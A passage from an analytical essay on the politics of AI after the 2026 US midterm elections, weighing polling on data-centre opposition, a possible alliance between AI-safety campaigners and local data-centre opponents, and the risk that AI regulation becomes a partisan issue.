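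The 56 percent figure also doesn't measure how many people put data centres first. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns. The figure doesn't measure which way the issue swayed people either, since a supporter of data centres could also call them a major factor.

The Blaze's opinion article *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) is more sceptical, citing a New York Times and Siena poll in which AI and data centres ranked nineteenth among issues. It also repeats a claim by Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, that Democrats running for governor did better if they did not support data-centre bans. However, Democrats who promised to pause construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party had not held for decades. Such candidates are hard to compare because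 a promise that works in one state might fail in another.

Survey research offers some evidence that opposition to data centres affected how people voted. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their own communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

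CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who called themselves Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty outweighed their opposition to data centres.

Politicians' behaviour before the election is better evidence of electoral pressure than any of these polls. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost. In Florida, Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him for governor. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) reports that 659 Democratic advertisements mentioned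 data centres in this election cycle, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. Both parties had come to fear or hope that data centres would decide races, whether or not they decided many.

### The case for an alliance

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe could try to win support from the neighbours of data centres instead of building a public of their own. Both groups oppose the same companies, which want to build data centres and to be free to train more powerful systems. Both also have an interest in the data centres themselves, since training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing power.

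A national pause on data centre construction is the demand that suits both groups best. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support one, according to Techyes (2026). Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which opposes the idea, reports that Sanders used the November ballots to argue for a national ban. Towns would get no new data centre next door, and people worried about extinction would get a limit on how fast companies could add computing power. But companies could still train dangerous systems in the data centres they already have.

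Some politicians are already combining the two concerns, and going further than a campaign about electricity bills required. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator re-elected in Georgia, attacked technology executives in his victory speech for building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Miller and Morris quote Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, as saying that her party should make halting advanced AI development and banning superintelligence a priority from the first day.

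Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that data centres stand for wider fears about lost jobs, rising energy prices and corruption. CBS News found some support for this, since people who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose a local data centre. If he is right, campaigners may be able to persuade opponents to ask what the data centres are used for. Message tests suggest that it is easier to start that conversation with work and children than with extinction.

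### Where the aims diverge

People's reasons for opposing data centres are less encouraging for this strategy. In the August survey reported by Talking Points Memo, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general. Her side won without any argument about AI itself, with nearly 77 percent of the town's voters approving a ban.

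Companies can also remove many local grievances without making AI safer. They can pay for their own power supply, build away from houses and offer more to the town. An industry group announced a voluntary pledge along these lines after the vote. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fall under the 25-megawatt limits that many Ohio campaigners want. Each concession might satisfy some of the people an alliance depends on.

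Local victories have done little so far to limit the industry's total computing power. Tom's Hardware counts more than 300 local bans, but they had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. It expects another 38 gigawatts to come into operation by 2027. Techyes cites a much larger estimate from Data Center Watch, that opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of development. The figures measure different things, since residents can delay a project without a formal ban. The National Law Review adds that limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable. Companies that already have data centres could therefore gain when residents oppose their competitors' projects.

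The prospective allies do not always trust each other, either. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists concerned with extinction and opponents of data centres seemed so disconnected. The audience laughed. Marx has described stories of an AI apocalypse as science fiction that makes companies' products sound more powerful and distracts from ordinary harms. Lennard (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

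Money makes this distrust worse. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI industry contributions a political liability, but Public First's largest donor is an AI company. If Guardrails Alliance fully succeeds, candidates will also have reason to refuse Public First's help. Lasher, who supports stricter regulation, made a popular appeal of this kind when he promised to ignore both companies. An alliance built on hostility to the industry may therefore have to do without some of the money that has funded campaigns about catastrophic risk.

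### The risk of partisan division

Public First supported candidates in both parties so that AI safety would not become associated with only one. An alliance with the data-centre movement could associate it with the Democrats, who gained most from the data-centre issue in 2026. A year earlier, Weigel had described worry about AI as widespread and not tied to either party.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined an earlier period when the parties cooperated. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and did four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both showed broad bipartisan support, including for some regulation that might have been expected to divide the parties. AI was so new that legislators had no party line to follow. Sponsors could call on academics whom both parties trusted, and industries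 that AI was disrupting did not always side with its developers.

Those sponsors also practised what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Because AI affects so many areas, a sponsor can choose which policy subsystem handles a bill. For example, a sponsor can take a rule about software that sets insurance prices to insurance regulators, who may have worked together for years. The same concern about unfair software would meet more resistance if the sponsor presented it as part of the national argument over policing and race.

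Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set the parties against each other:

- **The definition of the problem.** A new technical danger may belong to nobody, while corporate greed is a familiar Democratic theme.
- **The policy tool.** Studying a problem or requiring a report offends fewer people than banning a product.
- **The people who take part.** Academics may reassure both parties, whereas civil rights groups or technology executives may alienate one of them.
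- **The subsystem.** Some areas, such as criminal justice, already divide the parties.

Researchers found that cooperation between the parties became harder as AI moved into policy areas identified with one party, lobbying became more coordinated, and legislators turned from mild measures to stronger ones. The evidence for early cooperation is limited because only about 2 percent of the legislators invited to the survey responded, and the case studies covered only bills that had passed, which are more likely than failed bills to have had support from both parties. The research also ended before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most voters and before anyone had founded an AI super PAC.

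All four conditions had become less favourable by November 2026. Democrats presented data centres as an issue of affordability and billionaires' power, two of their strongest themes. The proposed policy was often a ban or a moratorium. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders came from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and teachers' unions helped to fund Guardrails Alliance, so Republicans could easily see both groups as Democratic organisations. A fight over data centres also brings AI into energy and environmental policy, where the parties already disagree.

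Division matters more because one party usually can't pass a law by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed to the 60 votes after the election when he advised supporters of regulation to seek a broad coalition. Leading the Future benefits from the same rule, since it only has to stop a bill or weaken it. It therefore has a reason to support so many safe candidates, although some of them, including Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in Koltai's study, have since called for federal guardrails.

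Republicans have not settled on a position. Miller and Morris report that the party's representatives are under pressure to support tougher rules before 2028, and quote the conservative activist Amy Kremer, who said Republicans had bet on AI money and ignored their voters. In the August survey, half of Republicans opposed data centres near their homes, even though Trump had told people to welcome them. But the Republicans who accepted Public First's help mostly lost, which gives their colleagues little reason to copy them.

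Subsystem shopping may help advocates keep some Republican support while Democrats campaign about data centres. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah whom Public First supported, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Her proposal puts one catastrophic danger into national security policy, where experts and officials from both parties already work together and nobody has to take a side on data centres, but this also returns the danger to the kind of subsystem that rarely has a public.
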